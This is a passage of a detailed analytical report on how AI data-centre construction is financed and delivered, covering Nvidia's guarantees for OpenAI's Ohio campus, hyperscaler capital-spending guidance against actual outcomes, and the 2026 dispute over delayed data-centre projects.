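OpenAI's losses make it hard to persuade lenders that the company will pay rent for 20 years, so Nvidia provided a guarantee for the campus in Pike County, Ohio. Nvidia had considered guaranteeing about $250 billion, and its shares fell about 4.5% during the day when that figure became public in July. By 14 August, the Wall Street Journal was reporting an amount below $120 billion, and three days later the companies settled on $105 billion, according to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong,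 2026). A photo caption in the same Fortune article calls the guarantee a "$105 billion investment".

Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults, and then only defined parts of the rent and power bills, up to the cap, so the guarantees are not an investment. Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease begins, so Nvidia's exposure is essentially zero until the first lease begins. The guaranteed amount rises as SB Energy completes each of nine construction phases, then falls over each phase's 20-year lease. Nvidia expects the first phase to be completed in its fiscal year 2029, which starts in early 2028. The guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

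The guarantees cover about 4.25 gigawatts of IT power, and Nvidia has an option to back another 3.8. The total is roughly 8 gigawatts, so the 10 gigawatts in the headlines are probably facility power. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. In return for the guarantees, the site will use only Nvidia hardware, with limited exceptions.

Under the 2025 letter, Nvidia would have paid OpenAI for every gigawatt that opened. In Ohio, it pays nothing if all goes well and would owe the most if OpenAI failed after the buildings were finished. The Ohio arrangement makes it easier for SB Energy to borrow, but gives OpenAI no cash for the chips, which are most of the cost.

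### Where the Oracle and AMD deals stand

OpenAI's contract with Oracle, reported in 2025 at about $300 billion over five years, is further along than either Nvidia arrangement, since part of Abilene is already running. After a final round of fundraising in early November, Oracle announced that it had all the money it needed for the current phase of building for OpenAI, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). Some of that money comes from Oracle's own suppliers. The funding covers construction in this phase, but Oracle also needs OpenAI to pay its bills for years afterwards.

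In October 2025, OpenAI and AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, announced a deal for 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. As part of the deal, AMD gave OpenAI warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI can use the warrants in stages as it installs the chips and as AMD's share price rises.

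The clearest sign of progress since then came in November 2026. Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that the cloud company TensorWave had agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD capacity over six years. If that counts towards the 6 gigawatts, it is about 8% of the total. However, the contract is for future supply, so it does not show that the first gigawatt has opened.

In October OpenAI said it also planned to buy Google's TPU chips, and Oracle began offering them to its cloud customers (Parekh 2026, *AI*). This competition makes Nvidia's exclusive rights in Ohio more valuable, and suggests that Nvidia gave the guarantee partly to keep a competitor out.

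### Artificial demand or staged finance

Critics of circular deals argue that Nvidia is paying for its own sales. If it lends, invests or gives guarantees so that customers can buy chips, its revenue no longer shows how much compute people outside the industry want. Forecasters who read chip sales as a sign of demand would then be too optimistic, and sales could drop suddenly once the financing stopped.

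Nvidia reported that in the six months to July it added $31.0 billion to its shareholdings in private companies and had $164.3 billion of data-centre revenue. Even if those companies had spent all of that investment on Nvidia's chips, it would account for less than a fifth of the revenue. OpenAI is still important to Nvidia. It fits the description of an "AI research and deployment company" that, according to Nvidia's April filing, contributed a "meaningful amount" of revenue by renting computing power from Nvidia's customers.

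In addition to buying shares, Nvidia has promised $36 billion to cloud companies that buy its systems, through agreements to rent capacity from them. The cloud companies can sell that capacity to someone else at a better price, which reduces Nvidia's obligation. If they find no other customer, Nvidia pays. This is closer to artificial demand than the OpenAI letter was, because a cloud company can order chips before finding a user for them.

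The case for staged deals is that a supplier has to plan years ahead. Nvidia orders memory and other parts more than a year in advance, often under contracts it can't cancel, and it needs customers who will have buildings and power when the chips arrive. Paying in stages gives the customer a reason to build and limits the supplier's loss if the customer doesn't. The September letter worked well in this respect because Nvidia could reduce its investment without breaking a contract when it had doubts and no gigawatt of capacity had opened.

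But the stages only measure construction. A gigawatt of capacity can open on time and still have too few paying customers to cover its rent, and in Ohio Nvidia would then have to pay. Staging therefore protects Nvidia much less if OpenAI builds a project it can't afford than if OpenAI never builds it.

The evidence on demand at the end of 2026 is mixed. Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75% on its first earnings call after Huang's resignation (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). In early December, however, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, though OpenAI had been short of capacity in September. The direct loop looks too small to account for most of Nvidia's sales, but OpenAI's own expansion depends heavily on its suppliers' credit. To meet its latest forecast,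 OpenAI would have to triple its revenue to about $105 billion in 2027, and even then it expects to burn $40 billion.

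## Capital spending by the largest cloud companies

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta have so far paid for most of their data centres with profits from businesses that predate ChatGPT, whereas OpenAI has to raise outside money for almost everything it builds. The industry calls these four companies hyperscalers, usually with Oracle as a fifth. Their capital spending was about $250 billion in 2024 and about $410 billion in 2025, and they plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. Unlike the partners in Stargate, they have generally spent more than they first announced.

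### Guidance and what followed

The largest cloud companies announce their capital spending plans as guidance, a forecast for the coming year that they give investors along with their results. They revise it during the year, and by October most of the year's spending has already happened, so the fair test is to compare actual spending with the first forecast. For 2024, only Meta began with a range in dollars, while Alphabet and Amazon said little more than that spending would rise. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June and it mostly gives guidance one quarter at a time, so it is hard to compare with the others before 2026.

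The figures below are in billions of dollars. Those for 2024 and 2025 come from the companies' earnings reports. Most of those for 2026 come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly count of the four companies' spending. Alphabet's middle figure for 2026 comes from *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026), a note by the fund manager GSFM.

| Company and year | First guidance | Later guidance | Spent | Result as share of first guidance |
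|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | 30–35 | 30–37, 35–40, 37–40, 38–40 | 39.2 | 121% |
| Meta, 2025 | 60–65 | 64–72, 66–72, 70–72 | 72.2 | 116% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | 75 | 85, 91–93 | 91.4 | 122% |
| Amazon, 2025 | about 105 | about 118, about 125 | about 130 | 124% |
| Meta, 2026 | 115–135 | 130–145, 135–145 | 86 by September | 112% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | 175–185 | 180–190, 195–205 | 132 by September | 111% |
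| Amazon, 2026 | 200 | 220 | about 297 by September, with Microsoft | 110% |
| Microsoft, 2026 | about 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175, 170 | about 297 by September, with Amazon | 121% |

The last column uses the midpoint of each range and, for 2026, the latest guidance instead of actual spending. In each completed year, the companies spent 16% to 24% more than they had first forecast. Some analysts' estimates were even lower than the companies' first forecasts. Amazon's $200 billion guidance for 2026 was $50 billion above what Wall Street had expected, according to the Longterm Wiki.

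Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* found that the five companies' capex had grown by 70% a year since GPT-4 came out in 2023. Extending that trend gave $770 billion for 2026, which was higher than the companies and analysts were predicting at the time and is closer to what the companies now plan. The other four plan to spend $720–740 billion, so the five would reach $770 billion if Oracle spent $30–50 billion.

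The four companies look likely to meet their combined spending guidance for 2026. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so they need another $205–225 billion in the last quarter, and they spent about $210 billion in the third. Meta is the most likely to fall short, because it would have to raise its quarterly spending by at least 41% to reach the bottom of its range. Amazon could slow down and still meet its guidance. (Amazon's spending and guidance aren't exactly comparable, because Fitzgerald includes finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases, and Amazon's guidance covers only cash.) The only cut in the table is Microsoft's $5 billion reduction in October, which the company said was because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

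### Why guidance is more reliable than a pledge

The main reason is that the four companies had the cash. In the year to September 2025 they had a combined $209 billion of free cash flow, the money left from their operations after capital spending. They could have raised that spending by half without borrowing. Stargate's partners first had to persuade banks, investors and landlords, any of whom could refuse or ask for better terms.

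Guidance also covers only one year. Abilene's first building took sixteen months from land clearing to running chips, which was fast, so most of a company's spending on buildings in a given year follows from decisions it made the year before. The company has usually already ordered many of the chips too. A four-year pledge, by contrast, includes sites that nobody has chosen yet.

These forecasts can be checked because the companies publish their capital spending every quarter and auditors examine the annual accounts. Each company reports its forecast and its result in the same unit, whereas outsiders following Stargate have had to judge its progress by looking at roofs and parked cars. When Microsoft spent less than it had forecast, the shortfall became public within a quarter of the forecast.

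Executives who knowingly mislead shareholders also risk lawsuits, and missing a spending forecast by a wide margin makes investors doubt the company's other forecasts. But shareholders dislike overspending too, so a company has some reason to start with a modest forecast and raise it once sales have grown. This may explain part of the one-sided error in the table. Higher memory prices explain another part in 2026.

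There is physical evidence that the money turns into capacity. Microsoft and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, each reported adding at least a gigawatt in the last quarter of 2025, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026). A gigawatt is roughly what Abilene will have when all eight buildings are running.

### From capital spending to chips

Alphabet gives the clearest breakdown. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centres. Epoch AI's model of a typical site has almost the same split.

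Amazon spends a smaller share of its capex on servers and networks than Alphabet does because it also spends on shops and warehouses. Fitzgerald lists $51.1 billion in capex for AWS out of $78.7 billion for the whole company, which is 65%, although he writes "over 73%". If AWS divides its capex the way Alphabet does, about 42% of Amazon's total buys servers and networks.

Some of those servers have nothing to do with AI either, such as those that store photographs or run company payrolls, and the accounts don't separate them from AI servers. A common shortcut is to treat a company's capex in 2022, before the boom, as its normal spending and everything above that as AI. The four spent roughly $150 billion in 2022. By this method, about $580 billion, or four fifths, of their 2026 spending is for AI.

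Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October, up 110% from a year earlier. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) attributes $60.1 billion of this to hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Sales to the second group nearly tripled. The growth rates imply that sales to hyperscalers rose by about 71%, somewhat less than the 84% rise in the four companies' capex.

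If all four companies split their capital spending as Alphabet does, and only AWS's share is counted for Amazon, they spent about $119 billion on servers and networks in the third quarter. Nvidia's hyperscale revenue was about half that amount. The rest went on ordinary servers, memory, other suppliers' equipment and chips that Google and Amazon design themselves. The comparison is loose because Nvidia's quarter ends almost a month later and its hyperscale group may include other companies.

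Nvidia's figures come with a caveat, because Reuters reported in November that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating the company's accounting. Estrada (2026) points out in *With Jensen Huang back as CEO* that the focus of the investigation is unclear and that it has produced no finding of wrongdoing. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, had reportedly questioned how the company chose the AI start-ups whose loans it backed and how it valued the guarantees. Those concerns apply mostly to the $47.5 billion, since Microsoft and Alphabet don't need Nvidia's help to buy chips.

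By the end of 2025, the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, with almost 4 million of these coming from its own TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad.

Google has the most compute of the five companies, with about 35% of their total at the end of 2025, but it accounted for only 22% of the four companies' capex that year. Some of the difference arises because Amazon's capex includes warehouses and because compute builds up over several years. Google also pays much less for a TPU than it would for an Nvidia chip of the same speed, because it avoids Nvidia's high profit margin.

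These ownership figures don't independently prove that capital spending turns into chips, because Epoch AI estimates them partly from the companies' capital spending, along with Nvidia's disclosures and analysts' estimates.

### How much compute the extra dollars bought

The companies' capital spending rose by 64% from 2024 to 2025. Over the same period, the amount of AI compute newly installed worldwide rose 2.7-fold, according to Epoch AI. New compute per dollar of the companies' capital spending therefore rose by 65%. By this calculation, about half the growth in compute came from higher spending and half from more compute per dollar.

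Counting only spending above the 2022 level changes the result a lot. That spending grew from about $100 billion to $260 billion, or 2.6-fold, which by itself accounts for nearly all the growth in compute.

| | 2024 to 2025 | 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the four companies' total capex | 1.6-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Growth in their capex above $150 billion | 2.6-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Growth in new AI compute | 2.7-fold | about 2.5-fold |
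| Change in compute per dollar of total capex | +65% | +40% |
| Change in compute per dollar above $150 billion | +4% | +12% |

The 2026 compute figure is You's estimate of the yearly trend since 2024, because the year's sales are not complete. The spending figure is the midpoint of the October guidance.

The true figure probably lies between the last two rows. Total capex includes warehouses and ordinary servers, whose cost has grown slowly, so it understates how fast AI spending rose. Subtracting all of 2022's capex overcorrects, because Amazon was finishing a large warehouse expansion that year and cut back afterwards. If normal spending is closer to $100 billion, compute per AI dollar rose by about 30% in 2025 and a little over 20% in 2026. Gains of about that size are consistent with newer chips doing more work for the price.

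These figures compare four companies' spending with the whole world's chips, so the percentages support only rough conclusions. Still, it seems clear that the growth of new compute has slowed while the growth of spending has not. An earlier estimate by Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, put growth in compute at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, compared with You's 2.5-fold since 2024. A forecast that combines a 78% rise in capex with 2025's improvement in compute per dollar would have new compute growing 2.9-fold in 2026, which is probably too high.

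### The $3 trillion of future payments

The companies have also signed contracts for much larger payments in later years. At the end of October, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in such payments for the five hyperscalers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). Leases that have not started account for $1.3 trillion and other orders for $1.9 trillion. Most of this is commitment in the strict sense.

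Alphabet has the most, at more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta has over $800 billion, a little under half of it for future data-centre leases. Some leases run for 30 years. The totals include items unrelated to data centres, such as Meta's consumer hardware and Amazon's payments for films and other content. Bloomberg's count leaves out existing leases and debt, and its figures for Microsoft's orders date from June.

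Alphabet's total commitments grew by about $174 billion in the quarter to the end of September, while its capex was $51 billion. The total in July was $902 billion, according to 华尔街见闻's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's earlier count. By the end of September it was $1,076 billion, made up of $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases yet to begin and other obligations. Not all of this will go into Google's own data centres, because the company now also buys parts for TPU systems that it sells to others.

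Adding the $3 trillion to the companies' capex guidance would count some of the money twice. A server that Alphabet has ordered for 2027 is a commitment today and will be capex when it arrives. Electricity contracts, by contrast, are running costs and never appear in capex.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to disclose its own obligations when it sold shares to the public in November. It first reported $895.4 billion, of which $213.8 billion was conditional or could be terminated, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The remaining amount, about $682 billion, was unconditional and carried no right to terminate. An amended filing of 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

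Anthropic's payments are uneven, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months from October 2026. It expects a total of $451.6 billion to fall due before the end of 2030, an average of about $117 billion a year after the first twelve months. Nearly all of the remaining $449 billion is spread from 2031 to 2045, at about $30 billion a year. Only half of the headline figure is therefore relevant to a forecast of compute in this decade.

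For comparison, Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion. Some of its contracts require payment even if it doesn't use the capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it could still pay if demand were lower than expected. The $900.9 billion is nonetheless firmer than the $856 billion in OpenAI's July presentation to investors.

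Anthropic's total overlaps with the hyperscalers' $3 trillion because Google and Amazon order chips and lease buildings to supply Anthropic. If Anthropic could not pay, the two companies would still owe their suppliers and landlords.

### AI investment outside the largest companies

Capital spending by the largest cloud companies is usually used as a proxy for all AI investment. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) argues that this understates AI investment worldwide and overstates it in the United States. Analysts' forecasts of these companies' capital spending totaled $794 billion for 2026, while Goldman's economists estimate about $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States.

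The estimate starts with capital spending by the largest cloud companies and subtracts the 2022 level, on the assumption that nearly all growth since then has gone to AI. It adds spending above 2022 levels by other listed US and foreign companies with a stake in AI, as well as media-reported spending by important private firms. It excludes finance leases where possible, because the hardware's owner may have already counted that spending. It divides the total by country using the locations of announced projects.

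This method puts the hyperscalers' own AI spending at roughly $640 billion, which leaves about $360 billion of Goldman's $1 trillion for everyone else. That share is plausible, since companies outside the five hyperscalers owned 29% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and customers other than hyperscalers now account for 44% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. But Goldman's list includes Korean companies with a large exposure to AI, which are probably spending more on memory factories than on data centres. The $1 trillion therefore measures investment in the whole industry, and only part of it buys compute that is usable this year.

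Goldman Sachs checked the total in two other ways, one based on the profits of companies that supply the build-out and the other on government statistics and trade data. Both also gave around $1 trillion. The methods agree less well for earlier years, and the economists say some of their assumptions are hard to verify. Using announced projects to work out where investment happens is the weakest step, because many of those projects change or move.

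### Paying for 2027

The hyperscalers' spending guidance has been reliable largely because they could pay for the spending themselves, and that is changing quickly. The four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. The twelve-month total dropped by $88 billion in the last quarter, and another fall of that size would take it below zero. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion, partly because of a European fine and parts for the TPU systems it sells.

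Poleg's *Hyperscaler capex vs. revenue* uses securities filings to show that the five companies' capital spending has grown more than twice as fast as their revenue since 2021. A company in this position can't rely on past profits alone and has to borrow from lenders, who can refuse or charge more interest. Oracle was the first to have negative free cash flow and expects it to turn positive again only in 2028. The research firm Gartner has warned that much of the spending may never pay off.

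Outside investors are also funding some of the construction, which keeps it out of the companies' capex. Meta will pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, other investors will pay the remaining $33 billion or so, and Meta will rent the projects from 2028 and 2029. As such arrangements spread, capex guidance will cover less of what the companies are adding, and its record of accuracy will be less useful for predicting compute.

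None of this has slowed the companies' spending plans so far. Amazon says it will spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, Alphabet expects a significant increase, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion for the four companies is likely. Campbell Hutcheson argues in an Epoch AI case study of Anthropic that finance is unlikely to be the next constraint on compute at the leading developers. In August, the early indicators Goldman tracks, such as Asian imports of chip-making machines and rental prices for AI chips, were close to their highest since 2022.

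A sharp fall in spending in 2027 therefore looks unlikely, and the signed contracts would make it difficult for the companies to cut back that much even if they wanted to. Later years are harder to predict. If AI revenue is lower than expected, a company can stop ordering chips fairly soon, but it will keep paying rent on buildings for decades. Companies would then cut spending on chips first, which is the part that adds compute.

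## The dispute over delayed data centres in 2026

Developers have also announced data centres beyond Stargate and the cloud companies' own buildings. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate published a count of hundreds of projects and forecast that 30–50% of the capacity due to open that year would be late. News outlets soon turned this into a claim that half of America's new data centres faced delay or cancellation. SemiAnalysis, another research firm, replied in June that most of the supposedly delayed capacity never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026.

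### How Sightline counted

According to *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), the database behind the forecast covers 777 projects worldwide, totalling 190 gigawatts. Sightline includes projects larger than 50 megawatts that developers announced in 2024 or later. About 140 of the projects, totalling at least 16 gigawatts, were due to open in 2026. By February, about 5 gigawatts of that was under construction. There was no visible building work on the other 11 gigawatts, although a large data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

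Because Sightline starts from announcements, it misses campuses that companies announced before 2024 or never publicised. It also depends on what developers disclose. QTS publishes the status of its projects, but Amazon, Meta and the Stargate partners don't share their timelines, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026).

The forecast counts capacity as "delayed" if it doesn't open by the end of 2026, so a site that opens in January 2027 counts the same as one that opens in 2029. Cancellations were rare. Sightline knew of nine, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

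Sightline based its forecast that 30–50% of capacity would be late partly on 2025, when 26% of the expected capacity was delayed. Axios applies that 26% to the number of projects, but the share of projects delayed could be quite different from the share of capacity if large sites are delayed more often than small ones. The forecast is also more optimistic than Sightline's construction figures. If 30–50% of the 16 gigawatts is late, 8 to 11 gigawatts will open on time, including 3 to 6 that had not visibly started in February. Developers would have to build those in ten months, unless some of the sites were further along than the database showed.

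Later coverage dropped the caveats. In April, KSST Radio's *Half of Planned U.S. Data Centers for 2026 Delayed or Canceled* (2026) reported Sightline's figures for the United States, where developers had announced up to 12 gigawatts for the year and started about a third of the projects. The headline presented the upper end of a forecast as something that had already happened. In late July, Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026) attributed Sightline's worldwide figures to a recent study by Currence, which is Sightline's new name. The figure of 5 gigawatts under construction was by then five months old.

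### SemiAnalysis's reply

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that Sightline overlooked much of what companies are building. The two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction in North America, according to SemiAnalysis's satellite data.

They also argue that most of the 11 gigawatts came from speculative projects, which developers announce without money, a grid study or equipment orders. One company promised a 5-gigawatt campus called Data City, with 300 megawatts to open in 2026, but its website offered little beyond a contact button and satellite images showed no work. Another developer, Cloudburst, planned 50 megawatts in San Marcos, Texas, for 2026, but some public estimates counted the site's full 1.2 gigawatts for that year. SemiAnalysis no longer considers a project speculative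 once it has at least two of three things: land, a source of power and permits. It expects most other projects to open in 2028 or later.

Other counts support the claim that Sightline missed some sites. Sightline found that nearly 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity opened worldwide in 2025, whereas Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) gives 8.5 gigawatts for the United States alone. Amazon's cloud division added 3.8 gigawatts that year, according to ABI Research's *Top 25 largest data center companies*. The counts may define power differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

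There is also good evidence that inexperienced developers contribute to delays. According to BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), companies that have never built a data centre announced 52 of the 100 largest American projects. Hyperscalers take 5.3 years to develop a site and other companies 8.4, and nearly all of the difference arises before construction begins. Sightline doesn't dispute this, and Wang told Latitude Media that delays were worst among smaller and newer companies.

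SemiAnalysis's evidence that 2026 is on schedule is weaker. In six months it changed its year-end forecast by about 1% for buildings that North American hyperscalers build themselves, and by less than 5% for those that other developers build to rent out, but a stable forecast isn't necessarily accurate. Knuhtsen and colleagues say they "successfully predicted" that CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts by the end of 2026, but they wrote this in June, and the prediction matched CoreWeave's own guidance, not its actual year-end capacity. Their comparison with Sightline's 5 gigawatts is also loose, because Sightline counted only capacity due in 2026 and they don't give a delivery year for their own figure.

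They also describe delays at projects that were clearly not speculative. A campus in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius had about 25 megawatts running in December 2025, a quarter of what its developer had promised for that month. They now expect Stargate's New Mexico site to get its first power in 2029.

Both firms sell data on this market. SemiAnalysis sells its model to investors, technology companies and equipment makers, so it gains when customers distrust cheaper counts. It doesn't fully disclose its methods, and it kept part of the article for paying subscribers. Currence sells a service that scores how credible announced projects are, so it benefits from distrust of announcements. Its founders announce the service in Zou and Taylor's *The IPO boom is back, baby!*, along with an estimate that roughly half of announced American capacity will never get built.

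### What removing speculative projects does to the rate

If all the capacity under construction in February opens by December and nothing else does, Sightline's figures give a conversion rate of 5 ÷ 16, or 31%. The changes to the sample in the other rows are only illustrative.

| Sample | Due in 2026 (GW) | Opens in 2026 (GW) | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything announced | 16 | 5 | 31% |
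| Without 4 GW of speculative projects | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| Without 8 GW of speculative projects | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| Without 8 GW of speculative projects, plus 5 GW of overlooked sites | 13 | 10 | 77% |

Removing 8 gigawatts of speculative projects doubles the rate without adding any capacity. Only the last row shows more capacity, so SemiAnalysis's point about overlooked sites matters much more for forecasting compute than its point about speculative ones. A local official judging a new press release may find the 31% figure more useful, because nobody has filtered the announcements beforehand.

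The filter must also use facts that were available at the start, such as land and permits. If an analyst drops every project that hasn't broken ground, 100% of the projects left in Sightline's sample will have broken ground, whatever happens to the industry.

### How much opened in 2026

In the latest count of finished capacity, Goldman Sachs found that the United States added 2.2 gigawatts in the first quarter. At that rate, the total for the year would be 8.8 gigawatts, slightly more than in 2025. Goldman expected building to speed up and forecast another 11.5 gigawatts by December, for a total of 13.7.

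Goldman's forecast already allows for delays. In the past, about 72% of the data centres due within a year opened on time, and Goldman assumes about 60% will in the coming year. Dividing the forecast 11.5 gigawatts by 0.6 implies that developers scheduled about 19 gigawatts for the last three quarters, or about 21 for the whole year. Two other counts are close to the full-year figure. In *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* (2026), which uses weekly satellite images, SynMax gave a target of 22.6 gigawatts and expected at least 4 of them to be late. In June, The Register reported that the investment bank Jefferies had counted 24 gigawatts, half of it under construction.

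| Source | Due in the US in 2026 (GW) | Expected to open (GW) | Share on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline, applying its worldwide forecast | 12 | 6–8 | 50–70% |
| SynMax | 22.6 | at most 18.6 | at most 82% |
| Goldman Sachs | about 21 | 13.7 | about 64% |

Sightline's estimate of the share of announced capacity that would be late was close, since Goldman's figures imply 36%, which is within Sightline's range. SynMax grew more pessimistic during the spring, and by April its data indicated that almost 40% of American projects were at risk of falling behind, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*.

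SemiAnalysis was closer on the amount of capacity. Sightline's sample contained only about half of what was due in the United States, and even the first quarter's slow pace would produce more than the 6–8 gigawatts its figures imply. The total will probably be 9 to 14 gigawatts, which would exceed 2025's record. Reaching the upper half of that range would require a sharp acceleration after March, and there are signs of one. The property firm JLL counted more than 35 gigawatts under construction in North America early in the year, according to GlobeSt's *North American data center vacancy to remain zero for several years* (2026). By midyear the figure was 66 gigawatts, according to Data Center Frontier's *Reports*, though both totals include sites due in later years.

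Data centres can also open earlier than forecast. SynMax's *Drone imagery confirms Helios 1 DC01 operational* (2026) reports that a CoreWeave site called Helios began running in early July, when the data firm IIR Energy still listed its start as 30 November. SynMax had estimated early October. The site was a converted Bitcoin mine that already had buildings and power, so there was less construction for satellites to detect.

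### The projects due in 2027 and after

The gap between schedules and construction is wider for 2027. In May 2026 the bank JPMorgan found that builders had not started more than 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 and that another 7% was delayed, according to The Wall Street Journal's *America's Data Center Build-Out Is Falling Way Behind Schedule*. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* (2026) reports that land clearing had not begun by 4 August for about 20 of the 37 gigawatts due in 2027. The median project takes about 18 months from land clearing to completion, so at that pace a site cleared that week would open in February 2028.

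SynMax expects data centre completions in 2027 to total in the low 20s of gigawatts. That would be far more than in any earlier year, but well below the 36 gigawatts that Goldman assumes in its forecast of electricity demand.

GlobalData, a market-research firm, rated the data centre projects that developers had announced in 2025. According to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026), an article by two of its analysts, 526 of the 583 projects had not reached construction. GlobalData gave 31 of the 526 a high likelihood of reaching construction, 387 a medium one and 108 a low one.

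The 6% of projects with a high rating is weak evidence of failure. An AI data centre takes two to three years or more to permit, power and build, according to GlobalData's article, so few projects from 2025 could have been far along by June 2026. Nearly three quarters have a medium rating, which is hard to interpret. The projects announced in 2023 are better evidence, because an ordinary project from that year should be finished or nearly so. Developers had still not begun building 149 of them. The article doesn't give the total number of projects for 2023, so we can't calculate a failure rate.

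### Why American projects are late

Electricity is the largest obstacle, according to Business Report. Developers of roughly 600 gigawatts of proposed American projects are still looking for power, and only 183 gigawatts have construction or supply agreements with utilities. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the wait for a grid connection in several metropolitan areas at 7–10 years. BloombergNEF estimates that the grid has never connected more than 10 gigawatts of new data-centre demand in one year. Goldman expects demand to rise by 10 gigawatts in 2026 and 25 in 2027, so much of the growth will need power plants on site.

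Speculative projects make the queue longer for everyone else. Developers often apply in several regions at once and build only where they get the best terms. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand. SemiAnalysis considers 311 gigawatts of data-centre requests to be phantom demand. Speculative filings slowed after Texas began asking applicants for a study fee of at least $100,000 and proof that they controlled the land.

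A developer that gives up on the grid faces the same turbine shortage that Crusoe did at Abilene. It also needs step-up transformers, which raise the voltage of a generator's output, and the average wait for those is more than three years. Several large manufacturers have sold their main equipment three to four years ahead. Big buyers pay in advance to hold a place in the queue, so the shortage is hardest on new developers.

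Labour shortages can delay projects that already have power and equipment. Electricians are the scarcest workers, because every site needs them at about the same stage and other large construction projects compete for them. Nearly one in five American electricians is 55 or older, according to MEED. Goldman lists shortages of labour and supplies as the most common causes of delay, ahead of grid problems. That ranking may reflect its sample, since Goldman studies projects with an opening date and many projects waiting for power don't have one.

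Permits are a smaller but growing cause of the 2026 delays. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in three months. Its total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence firm, and sells the detailed version of its reports.

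The $130 billion includes both blocked and delayed projects. In the group's first study, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, $18 billion was blocked and $46 billion delayed. The $130 billion is also hard to convert into capacity. At Epoch AI's costs, it would pay for about 3.4 gigawatts of IT power with chips, or almost 11 gigawatts of buildings without them. SemiAnalysis argues that opponents mostly defeat proposals with no equipment on order and no opening planned for 2026. That fits the small effect on this year's construction, but developers may have needed some of the rejected sites for 2028. JLL now ranks community acceptance as the industry's greatest challenge.

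Lack of finance has held back few of the projects under construction. JLL estimates that North America's construction pipeline will need more than $700 billion of permanent debt through 2028. It says lenders are still offering project finance to both strong and weak borrowers, though on different terms. Customers have already claimed 95% of the capacity under construction. Speculative developers usually have no customer, which makes it hard for them to borrow the deposit for a transformer.

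## The United Kingdom's announcements

The British government adds up what private companies say they intend to spend on AI and publishes the total. Unlike SemiAnalysis, it doesn't check whether a developer has land, power or permits before counting an investment. In March 2026 the Guardian looked for the land, permits and contracts behind some of the largest sums and found much less than the press releases had suggested.

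### The headline figures

On 10 May 2024 CoreWeave announced a £1 billion investment in Britain (CoreWeave, 2024). Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, said the money would "bring two new data centres to our shores", and both were due to open that year. The company pledged another £750 million in October, according to Digiworld's *CoreWeave opens two initial data centres*.

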